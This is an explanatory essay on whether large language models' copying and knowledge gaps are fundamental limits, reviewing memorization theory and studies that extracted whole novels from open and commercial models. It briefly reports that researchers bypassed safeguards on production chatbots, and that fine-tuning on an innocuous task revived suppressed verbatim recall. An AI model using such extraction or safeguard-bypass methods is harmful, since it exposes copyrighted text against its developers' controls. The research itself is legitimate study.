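# Are the limits of large language models fundamental or early-stage? Copying and domain knowledge

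## What is claimed, and what "fundamental" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models are the core of chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Critics complain that the models repeat the text they learned from, that they pass on other people's ideas without credit, and that their knowledge of specialist fields is thinner than their fluency suggests. Defenders often concede these faults but answer that the technology is young. Who is right depends partly on how the models work and partly on what "fundamental" means, a word people use in quite different senses.

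### How a language model is made

Developers start by collecting text: web pages, books, transcripts of online videos and computer code. They clean it, filter out some harmful material and delete duplicates. Software then cuts it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are on average a little shorter than a word. The model is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers and joined by connections of differing strength. Numbers called weights set those strengths. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

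Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats one exercise across the whole collection: the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the uneven abilities of these systems, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", where "deserved" should get a high probability as the next word and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program compares the output with the token that came next in the text, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. In symbols, the model computes *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁), the probability of token *w*ₜ given all the tokens before it, and training reduces the sum of −log *p* over the whole text. An actual token that the model gave a tiny probability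 adds a large amount to this sum.

The training penalty depends only on how well the network predicts the next token, not on how it arrives at the prediction. The network can lower its penalty on a passage by memorizing it or by learning rules, such as those of grammar or arithmetic. Calling a model "just autocomplete" therefore describes the training task but doesn't establish what the network learned from it.

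Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result, a base model, can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, a stage called post-training. They train it on example answers. They also pay people to pick the best of several answers, then reward the model for producing answers like the ones chosen. For mathematics and code, where software can check the result, they reward correct solutions directly. Much recent work trains models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. According to the same report, improvement since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from sheer size.

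The public uses systems built around models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. Retrieval means looking up documents while answering, instead of relying on what the weights hold. A statement can be true of a model's weights but false of the system that uses them, and much of the argument about limits arises because some people mean the weights and others mean the system.

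### The complaints

The simplest complaint is that language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word, or nearly so. Researchers call it memorization when a model stores a particular piece of text in its weights, and extraction when a prompt gets the model to reproduce that text. Anyone who has the original text can compare it with the model's output to check a suspected case.

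Uncredited reuse means output that restates the substance of someone's work in other words without naming the source. It is harder to trace than copied wording because a search for matching phrases will miss it. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Mossel (2026) contrasts the view that models reason their way to new knowledge with the view that they retrieve other people's work and present it as their own. He calls such retrieval plagiarism when it happens in science, though he grants that models sometimes credit their sources correctly. The same lemma can count as a discovery or a copy, depending on whether the training text contains a near-duplicate, and the major commercial developers do not publish their training text.

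The complaint about specialist knowledge covers two problems. Some facts are written down so rarely that a model has little to learn them from, and other knowledge was never written down. Collins and Thorne (2026) address the second problem in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Collins is a sociologist who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, and Thorne is a computer scientist. They argue that the "fundamental problem" of language models is that these models depend on written text, while new science takes shape largely in talk among small groups of experts. They also say that unforeseeable developments could overturn their arguments.

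The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading systems at or above expert level on standardised tests, from undergraduate law to graduate science. It also reports that they still state falsehoods, do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, and struggle with unusual problems. The complaint that their knowledge is "thin" is about these failures, not general ignorance.

### Three senses of "fundamental"

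A **limit in principle** follows from a proof and holds for every system that meets the proof's assumptions. For example, no lossless compression program can make every file smaller, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so two different long files would have to shrink to the same short one. This limit matters little in practice, since the files people want to compress are full of repetition.

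A **limit of the method** remains as long as models are built mainly by predicting human text. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer-security researcher Carlini (2025) illustrates this kind of limit with ways of trying to reach the moon. A taller tower gets its builders closer, and a hot-air balloon gets them closer still, but neither will ever reach it, whereas a rocket can.

A **limit of the stage** is one that more data, larger models, more post-training or more tools can remove without a new method. The coarse pictures of early digital cameras were a similar limit, which manufacturers removed by fitting better sensors with more pixels.

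Most prominent critics are making claims about the method. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Marcus repeats an argument he has made since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of examples they learned from and tend to break down outside it. But he adds that deep learning is not dead and that other forms of it may yet thrive, especially ones that work better with explicit symbols. The success of such a system would therefore not count against his argument.

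In their online course *Modern-day oracles or bullshit machines?*, Bergstrom and West (2025), a biologist and an information scientist, teach students to be wary of forecasts that extrapolate from recent success. Their lesson *The First-Step Fallacy* refers to "fundamental limits to what these architectures can do". Part of their argument is about the method, because they expect rare situations to defeat a system that has no underlying logical model. But part is about the supply of training data, because they expect human-written text to run out.

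Even people who build the models use the word ambiguously. *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, saying of how much worse the models generalize than people do, "It's a very fundamental thing." In 2023 he argued that a network trained to accurately predict the next word learns a model of the world. He may have changed his mind, or he may be using "fundamental" to mean deep and hard to fix, which is compatible with next-word prediction being a sound start.

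Carlini doubts that anyone can yet draw the line. Physics explains why towers and balloons fall short of the moon, and he knows of no comparable law for language models, only a series of lines that people thought the models would not cross. He asks anyone who believes in such a limit to commit in advance to a specific one. It would be a mistake to file him as an enthusiast: he still expects some barrier, and admits that he has no idea what it will be. (He wrote this a week before joining Anthropic, as he disclosed.)

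People can agree on all the facts about a model's error and still disagree about whether it is fundamental. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly downloadable model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it output 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Suppose two readers agree that the date was rare or absent in the training text, that it can't be inferred from other facts about him, that a web search might turn it up, and that different post-training could have led the model to decline. One reader calls the fault fundamental, because no amount of skill at prediction recovers a date that follows no pattern. The other calls it early-stage, because a system with search and a better habit of declining would not show it. No experiment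 will settle this, because the first reader is talking about what prediction can put into the weights and the second about what a product can do with ordinary additions.

### What would count as evidence

The evidence for a limit in principle is a proof whose assumptions hold in the case at hand. Hallucination, the output of plausible falsehoods, shows how much depends on those assumptions. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that language models cannot be free of it and called it an innate limitation. The simplest argument of this type starts by listing every computable model as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and every possible prompt as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. It then defines a "ground truth" in which the correct answer to each *s*ᵢ differs from what *h*ᵢ outputs. Model *h*₀ is therefore wrong about *s*₀, *h*₁ is wrong about *s*₁, and so on, so every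 model errs somewhere, whatever its size, training data or network design.

The theorem has little to do with questions about birthdays or chemistry, because the "truth" in its proof is constructed only to contradict the models. It also concerns whether wrong answers exist, not how often people encounter them. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and strengthen it by proving that, for some ground truth, every model errs on infinitely many prompts. They then prove that the probability of hallucination can still be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data, a suitable training procedure and some prior knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. The two results are compatible because infinitely many errors can fall on prompts that people almost never enter, such as those longer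 than a billion characters. Their result leaves open whether any developer could collect enough data.

Hallucination can be proved either inevitable or avoidable, depending on how it is defined. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the ground truth as hallucination, so by their definition the same program would hallucinate almost constantly.

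In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), proofs of some claims lend credibility to others that have none. The paper presents five faults as intrinsic barriers, including hallucination, weak reasoning and poor use of long documents. For hallucination, it gives the listing argument. It attributes weak reasoning to training that rewards locally coherent text over logical inference, which is at most a limit of the training method. It attributes poor use of long documents partly to too little training at late positions in a text, which developers can change. One of the proofs also has a slip. To show that each model errs infinitely often, it pairs prompt number *k* with model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), which always equals *k*, so the construction as printed guarantees only one error for each model on the list. Suzuki and colleagues prove the infinite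 version separately.

A sound theorem can also stop applying when people use the models differently. Carlini mentions the argument that a language model has finite computational depth and so cannot reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. This is true for a single token, but a model that writes out its intermediate steps runs the network again for each token, so the bound does not apply to the whole answer.

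A fault is evidence of a limit in the method if it persists as models and their training data grow, which one bad score cannot show. Marcus relies on an experiment in which Apple researchers tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between pegs. A version of Claude solved fewer than 80 per cent of seven-disc problems and almost none with eight, though Marcus concedes that many people also fail at eight discs. These results cover only models from early 2025, and to support his claim Marcus would need to show that each new generation fails in the same way and for the same reason.

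A fault may survive several generations of models because of how they are tested. Kalai and colleagues trace some hallucination to pretraining, but attribute its survival through post-training largely to how the field scores its benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 tries. If developers keep selecting models by such scores, the fault will persist, but that won't be evidence of a limit in the method.

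A fault that shrinks with ordinary changes is evidence of an early-stage limit. But the test can mislead if its answers have leaked into the training text. *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Collins and Thorne raise a broader version of this worry. They attribute new models' success on puzzles that older models failed to the growing body of human writing about those puzzles, or to adjustments by the developers, rather than to better reasoning. The obvious safeguard is to use test questions written after the training data ended.

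There is no neutral way to decide which changes count as ordinary. Rewarding a model for checkable solutions in mathematics is now standard post-training, but it is no longer prediction of human text. If a fault disappears after a lot of this training, a defender will say the fault came from an early stage of the technology, and a critic can reply that the method has changed and the old method is still limited. Both descriptions fit the result, so anyone who claims that a fault has gone should also state what the developers did to remove it.

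## How models store and repeat their training text

Researchers understand fairly well how models come to repeat passages from their training text. They know much less about how often models do this when nobody is trying to make them.

### How a passage gets into the weights

Some paragraphs appear on hundreds of web pages. Each time such a paragraph comes up in pretraining, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make each token slightly more probable after the tokens before it. If a paragraph comes up only once, adjustments for other text can undo the effect. After hundreds of repetitions, the model may give almost all of the probability to the correct next token at every point in the paragraph. A model that does this will output the rest of the paragraph when given its opening words.

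*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Many English sentences could begin with "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley". Yet Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta lets anyone download, gives an overwhelmingly high probability to the words that J. K. Rowling wrote next. The rules of English can't account for that probability, so the model must have stored the passage.

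Carlini and other researchers measured what makes such storage more likely in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They varied the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurred in the training text and the length of the prompt, and extraction became more common as each of them increased. The effect of size matters for the larger dispute. If copying were an early-stage fault of the kind that bigger models outgrow, it should shrink with size, and on its own size makes it worse. (Developers have other ways to reduce it, such as deleting duplicates.)

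Repetition explains only part of memorization. Lemley and Cooper say that nobody has a general account of when and why a model memorizes a passage. Published estimates put the share of training sequences that models memorize at anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and each estimate holds only for the model, text and test used to produce it. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed picture that has lost its fine detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), amend the comparison by saying that the picture is blurry in most places but perfectly sharp in some.

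Researchers cannot yet identify which of a model's weights store a given novel, so they infer memorization from whether they can extract the text. Extracting it shows that the text was in the weights, but failing to extract it is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because another prompt might have worked or a filter might have blocked the text after the model produced it. Estimates of memorization have tended to rise as tests have improved, and Lemley and Cooper expect later methods to find more.

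### Extraction probability and the 50-token test

The probability that a model outputs a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. If every token of a 50-token passage has probability *q*, the whole passage has probability *q*⁵⁰. Small differences in *q* therefore make an enormous difference to the result:

- At *q* = 0.99, the passage appears in about 60 per cent of attempts.
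- At *q* = 0.9, it appears in about 0.5 per cent of attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.00515)ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at about 580 attempts.
- At *q* = 0.3, the probability is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, so in practice the passage never appears.

If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce the whole passage about 0.5% of the time. A person who tries the prompt five times will probably see no copying, even though the passage is stored in the weights. If a million people sent that prompt, about 5,000 of them would receive the passage word for word.

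These figures assume that the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, as chatbots commonly do. The software can instead always take the most probable token. A token with probability 0.9 is always the most probable, so the same weights would then produce the passage at 0.9 on every attempt instead of one in 200. Lemley and Cooper report that methods without randomness can often recover text nearly word for word even when its probability under random drawing is only 0.1 per cent, an average of about 0.87 per token.

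In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of text that they know was in the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it outputs the next 50 (about 37 words) exactly. The match has to be this long to rule out coincidence, since any two long English texts share short phrases. Suppose a fluent model has never seen a passage but gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.3. Five words are roughly seven tokens, and 0.3⁷ is about 1 in 4,600, so five-word matches will turn up regularly in a large amount of output, but 50-token matches will not. Some real text is much more predictable than other text (a legal notice compared with a poem, for example), so the threshold is a convention with a wide margin of safety rather than an exact boundary.

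Even a long, exact match between a model's output and a source text does not show what is in the model's weights if the prompt supplied the text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the simplest case, in which somebody gives a chatbot a sentence from a novel and tells it to repeat the sentence. A sound experiment has to exclude both coincidence and this kind of leakage. The best check on both is a negative control, in which researchers run the same procedure on text that the model cannot have seen.

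### Whole books from a downloadable model

Cooper, Lemley and others tested 50 books on 17 downloadable models. With such models, researchers can read off the probability of every token instead of waiting for a passage to appear. Lemley and Cooper describe the most extreme case. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the start of the first Harry Potter book and got back a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, a 99.2 per cent match with the original. Most of the differences were in formatting, or were American spellings where the reference copy had British ones. The same model produced hundreds of pages of Orwell's text from the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

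At every point in these books, given 50 tokens, the model has a better than 95 per cent chance of producing the next 50 exactly, which is an average of about 0.999 per token. Even so, a program drawing tokens at random from the model's probabilities would almost never reproduce the whole novel without an error. The book is a little over 100,000 tokens long, or about 2,000 stretches of 50, and at 95 per cent per stretch, the chance of getting them all right is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴. The researchers got the complete text because they used a search that keeps to the most probable continuations and involves no chance, so the same prompt returned the same book each time.

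Court records in Richard Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta show that his novel *Sandman Slim* was also in Llama's training data. By contrast, though, the researchers never got a near-exact passage from this book, even when they prompted the model with its opening sentences and tried prompts of various lengths. The model instead produced a plausible imitation that named the hero, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. So the model had retained some facts about the book but not its wording, or at least not enough of the wording for present methods to recover.

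Both sides of the wider argument overgeneralize from cases like these. The results for *Sandman Slim* are evidence against critics' claim that models are just copies of their training text, and those for *Harry Potter* are evidence against a company's claim that its model contains no copies. The difference between versions also gives some reason to doubt that the problem will fade by itself. Lemley and Cooper report that the newest of three Meta models of about the same size memorized more of these books than the earlier two, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

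### Whole books from commercial systems

It is easy to extract text from a downloadable model without chatbot training, but companies say their products have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They tried thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. From each book, they supplied only a short piece of the opening. They had to bypass safeguards to get some of the results.

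They scored the outputs strictly. Software looked for runs of words that the output and the book had in common, joined runs separated by tiny gaps, and threw away everything that did not add up to at least 100 matching words, nearly three times the usual minimum. It also ignored passages that came out in the wrong order. The score is the share of the book's words that survived all this, so it probably understates the copying. For the first Harry Potter book, the best run on each system gave these results:

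| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact run | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because they used different settings for each system and were trying to extract as much text as they could, not to make a fair comparison. GPT-4.1's 4 per cent still amounts to some 3,200 words. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which reveals little about how much of the later chapters its weights hold.

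Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94 per cent of each of four books: *Harry Potter*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered far less, usually 10 per cent of the book or under. The four novels are among the most reprinted and quoted in English, and the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, so averaging the results would not give a valid figure for books in general.

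The negative control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, well after the training data for all four systems ended. None of the systems passed the opening test on this book, which is good evidence that the procedure detects stored text rather than an ability to predict how novels continue.

Much of the remaining output did not count as copying by this standard, though it often kept the book's plot, themes and character names. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but it produced a scene in which the same characters meet the same fate as in the book, written in different sentences.

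### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported more alarming results in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 extra training on the seemingly harmless task of expanding plot summaries into prose in the style of a named author. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of this extra training. According to their abstract, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. It made little difference whose books were used for the extra training, and even a model given extra training only on Haruki Murakami's novels output text by more than thirty other authors. Liu and colleagues conclude that the books had been in the weights since pretraining and that the extra training made them accessible again.

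The 85 to 90 per cent figure depends on how the study measured coverage. The study split each of 81 books into passages of 300 to 500 words and collected 100 outputs for each passage. It then searched each output for runs of five or more consecutive words that also occur anywhere in the book. A word in the book counted as covered if it was part of at least one such run in any output.

Cooper, who co-wrote both book studies described above, published a critique in September 2026, saying that people preparing lawsuits had been asking about the paper. Cooper accepts that the longest copied runs, of several hundred words, are genuine, but rejects the coverage figure for three reasons.

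A five-word match is too short to show copying, because a run like "two cups on the table" could come from a particular novel or from any fluent writer of English. The score also pools accidental matches from every output, and a book of 300 passages yields 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Liu and colleagues reported coverage of 20 to 51 per cent even though no output copied more than 20 words in a row from the passage it was meant to expand.

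The summaries may also have leaked the text. They follow the order of the original sentences and keep names and some exact phrases. Liu and colleagues removed any five-word run that appeared in both the prompt and the output, but a model can still reassemble a sentence from words scattered through the summary. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam, and a decision to go down to the marsh. If the model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the invented book contains those eight words, the software counts a match.

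Finally, Liu and colleagues did not run their procedure on books published after the models' training, where any coverage would be a false positive. As a control, they did give the models their extra training on machine-written stories, and they described the result as almost no extraction. But GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that test. Cooper points out that it is inconsistent to treat that score as negligible in a control but as extraction of a fifth of a novel in the main experiment.

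An apparent revision of the paper includes some of the figures that Cooper had found missing, and they largely support Cooper's first objection. In the tests across authors, average coverage was 48.5 per cent, and 76.6 per cent of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more accounted for 5.6 per cent of covered words, or roughly 3 per cent of a typical book. Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6 per cent as proof that the coverage does not come from short generic matches, but their own breakdown shows that most of it comes from short matches.

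They also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. They scored each book against outputs that the models had written from summaries of unrelated books, and coverage averaged 11.1 per cent. This is well below 48.5 per cent, so coincidence can't explain all of the coverage. But the test doesn't answer Cooper's second objection, because a summary of an unrelated book can't leak the names and events of the book being scored. Another new analysis does address leakage. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the similarity between a summary and its passage had almost no correlation with the length of the longest copied run. But this analysis tests the longest runs, which Cooper had already accepted, and not the short ones that make up most of the score.

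GPT-4o's copied runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 per cent of *The Hunger Games*. Leakage is a poor explanation for these, partly because 39.9 per cent of GPT-4o's runs longer than 20 words came from a different passage than the one in the summary. So the extra training did bring out a great deal of memorized text from a few very popular books. The claim that models can reproduce most of an ordinary copyrighted novel in this way will remain unproven until somebody runs the test on books the models can't have read.

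Another experiment in the paper separates memorization from extraction. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both before and after its chatbot training. On the five-word measure, the version without that training covered 92 per cent of a test book and produced an unbroken run of 2,680 words. The chatbot version scored between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent on the books tested. After Liu and colleagues trained it further on Murakami's novels, it scored between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. The measure's weaknesses still apply, but a rise that large is hard to explain by coincidence. Those novels could not have taught the model the text of other people's books, so the chatbot training must have suppressed the copying while leaving much of the text in the weights.

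### Copying in ordinary use

All of these researchers set out to make models copy. Their results can't be converted into a rate of copying for ordinary requests, such as help with a letter or an explanation of photosynthesis, because people making those requests don't begin by typing the first line of a famous novel. Lemley and Cooper call the frequency of unintended copying "poorly understood". They know of only two studies that come close to measuring it, both in limited and controlled settings. These are *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, by Aerni and others, and a paper by Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi on a method for disrupting memorized sequences.

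As a baseline, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, without any extra training, the same detailed plot summaries and asked it to write each passage in the author's style, as real users might. Across all 81 books, no copied run was longer than 26 words, below the usual minimum of 37. The outputs followed the plot but used different sentences. This suggests that, at least for fiction, long verbatim copying is rare when the user does not ask for it, even when the request clearly points to a particular book. However, the test covered only one model and one kind of text. The result may differ for song lyrics, standard legal wording or common computer code, which are short, widely repeated and often wanted word for word.

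Measuring copying properly would require a large sample of real requests and a searchable copy of the training text. The companies have both but don't publish them. Outsiders can compare outputs with the public web, but a match doesn't prove that the model copied the text, and text from a book that was never online won't match at all. This is the weakest part of the evidence on copying, and the part that matters most to ordinary users.

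### Whether the weights contain a copy in law

If a model's weights count in law as containing a copy of a novel, then making or downloading the model is copying, even if nobody ever asks it for the novel. (In the United States the developer could still argue fair use.) European courts gave two different answers in November 2025. In a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court held that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, which appeared in its outputs. An appeal was pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The cases involved different models, media and evidence, so both courts could be right on their facts. American courts have not yet decided the question.

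*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by Haviv and others, argues that recovering a text from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. By Lemley and Cooper's account, the paper compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program must interpret the signals before a recognizable image appears. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program of that kind, since the model that was trained on the text also generates it. Their reply seems right for *Harry Potter*, where a model given a snippet of the opening reproduces 304 pages that the snippet could hardly have contained.

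Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a practical approach and ask how easily a person can get the work out of the model. Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in several of these cases. On that approach, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. Works in between are harder to classify. Suppose a prompt returns a book's exact wording once in a thousand attempts and other text the rest of the time. If the model contains the one output that matches a book, it is hard to explain why it doesn't also contain the 999 that match nothing anyone has written.

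## How much of the copying can be removed

Two lines of theory address whether developers could build a model that never recites its training text. One holds that an accurate learner has to memorize some of its examples, and the other that a model can store only a small fraction of them. These claims are compatible, and neither rules out removing most of the word-for-word copying described so far.

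### Why accurate learners memorize

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves a theorem about classification, the task of giving each example a label. Suppose a program learns to name birds from *n* labelled photographs, in which a few species appear thousands of times and a great many appear only once. If the other photographs give no clue to the name of a species that appears once, the program must either store the name with that one picture or get the species wrong. Storing it helps if the species makes up about one in *n* of all the birds, because others like it will turn up later, but it hardly helps if the species makes up only one in a billion. A single photograph doesn't reveal how common the species is, so the program has to store the useless cases to get all the useful ones.

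In its simplest form, the theorem is an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + *τ*₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

Here *τ*₁ is the average share of future cases that belong to a kind the learner has seen exactly once. If *α* is the frequency of a kind, then *τ*₁ = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[*α*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹]. The denominator is proportional to the chance of seeing a kind exactly once in *n* examples, and the extra *α* in the numerator is the chance that the next case belongs to that kind.

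Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are one-offs, meaning the only examples of their kind, and *τ*₁ is at least about 0.47/*n*. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that only guesses at the one-offs gets nine in ten of them wrong. This adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to an error that could otherwise be about 15 per cent.

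Experiments on images fit the theory. Differentially private training mathematically limits how much any single example can affect the result, so it also limits memorization. Feldman cites classifiers that scored 98 per cent on handwritten digits with this protection and 99.2 per cent without it. On photographs of house numbers, they scored 82.7 per cent with it and 92.8 per cent without it.

Feldman's learner has to memorize only a label, such as the name of a bird. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) went further in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, where one of their tasks is a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each kind of example has its own random string of *d* bits. A training example gives the name of the kind and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and with a few bits flipped. In the test, the learner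 gets another such beginning and has to predict the next bit.

Brown and colleagues prove that any learner with near-optimal accuracy must encode a fixed share of all the *nd* bits in its training data, including bits that are pure noise. In the next-bit task, the learner must encode a large set of one-off examples almost completely, because the test could cut a string off at any point, even though the learner will have to predict only one bit. The proof holds for any learning algorithm, not only neural networks, and they conclude that such memorization is "a fundamental property of learning".

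The result assumes that knowing one string tells the learner nothing about the others, whereas passages of English share grammar, vocabulary and facts. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. The amount of data also matters. With *N* equally common kinds and *N* examples, more than a third of the examples are the only one of their kind, but with a few times *N* log *N* examples almost none are, which weakens the bound. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such results carry over to more typical data.

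Even where the assumptions hold, neither theorem requires a model to output long passages. Brown and colleagues measure the information in the model and leave open whether anyone could recover it efficiently, though in their own experiments simple attacks on small classifiers recovered over 97 per cent of the bits of one-off examples. Both proofs also depend on examples that occur once, while the passages that researchers extract from language models are mostly ones that occur many times, so a developer can't cite either theorem to defend a model that recites a best-seller.

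### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random strings. Nothing about a random string can be worked out from other strings, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have stored something about it. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. As the researchers added strings, the total that a model stored rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per weight for models with 16-bit weights and 3.83 for models with 32-bit weights. Their overall estimate is about 3.6 bits per weight.

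At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 31 gigabytes. Recent models of this size train on around 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues put at about 7 terabytes. That looks low for plain text, which would fill some 60 terabytes at a little over four characters per token, but it is a reasonable guess at the text's size after very good compression, at 3.7 bits per token. The compressed size is the fairer comparison because the capacity figure counts only information that can't be compressed further. By this estimate, the model could hold less than half of one per cent of its training text, even if it used its weights for nothing else.

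The largest model in the capacity measurements had about 20 million weights, so applying the figure to 70 billion is an extrapolation by a factor of 3,500. The figure also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for memorizing random labels, and notes that such measured maxima are not upper limits. Even so, a model with 70 billion weights cannot be a full copy of its training text, however well it compresses. At 16 bits each, the weights can hold no more than 140 gigabytes under any training method, which is 2 per cent of 7 terabytes.

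The model can easily hold some books. At 3.7 bits per token, the first Harry Potter book would need less than 50 kilobytes. A thousand books of that length would fit in about 50 megabytes, or roughly 0.16 per cent of the model's estimated capacity.

Repetition largely determines which texts a model memorizes. Storing a passage uses capacity once but lowers the training loss every time the passage appears, so storing a text with a thousand copies helps much more than storing a text with one. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text from which they had carefully removed every duplicate. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. With enough text, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for sequences the models had never seen, so the remaining matches were due to predictable text rather than memorization.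 This result is an average for small models and clean data, and it doesn't rule out occasional memorized passages.

Given the capacity figures, both lines of theory can also be true. Brown and colleagues prove that near-optimal accuracy on their tasks requires a model about as large as the data. A language model is far smaller than its training text, so it must lose some accuracy on material that resembles those tasks.

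### Removing duplicates

If repetition drives copying, deleting repeated text before training should reduce it. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the standard experiment, in which Lee and others trained models with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on a web collection with and without its duplicates. When writing without a prompt, the models trained on the cleaned text produced about a tenth as much memorized material as those trained on the original, counting exact matches of 50 tokens.

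Models still recite books even though deduplication is now routine, partly because software that deletes exact copies leaves slightly altered ones behind. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined The Pile, a widely used training dataset, and found that among sequences that occur 32 times word for word, one in ten has more than 32 further copies with small changes. According to the summary in *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deleting duplicates from prompts, an altered copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one.

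Deleting repeated documents may also make a model worse. In a small-scale experiment in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), a model trained with repeated documents predicted new text better than one trained without those documents. Developers repeat some text on purpose for the same reason, giving their best sources extra weight late in training.

### Leaving tokens out of the training penalty

Another remedy keeps the repeated text but changes what the model learns from it. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes the "goldfish loss", which leaves about one in every *k* tokens out of the training penalty. The model still uses those tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. When it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and one wrong guess usually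 makes the text that follows diverge from the original.

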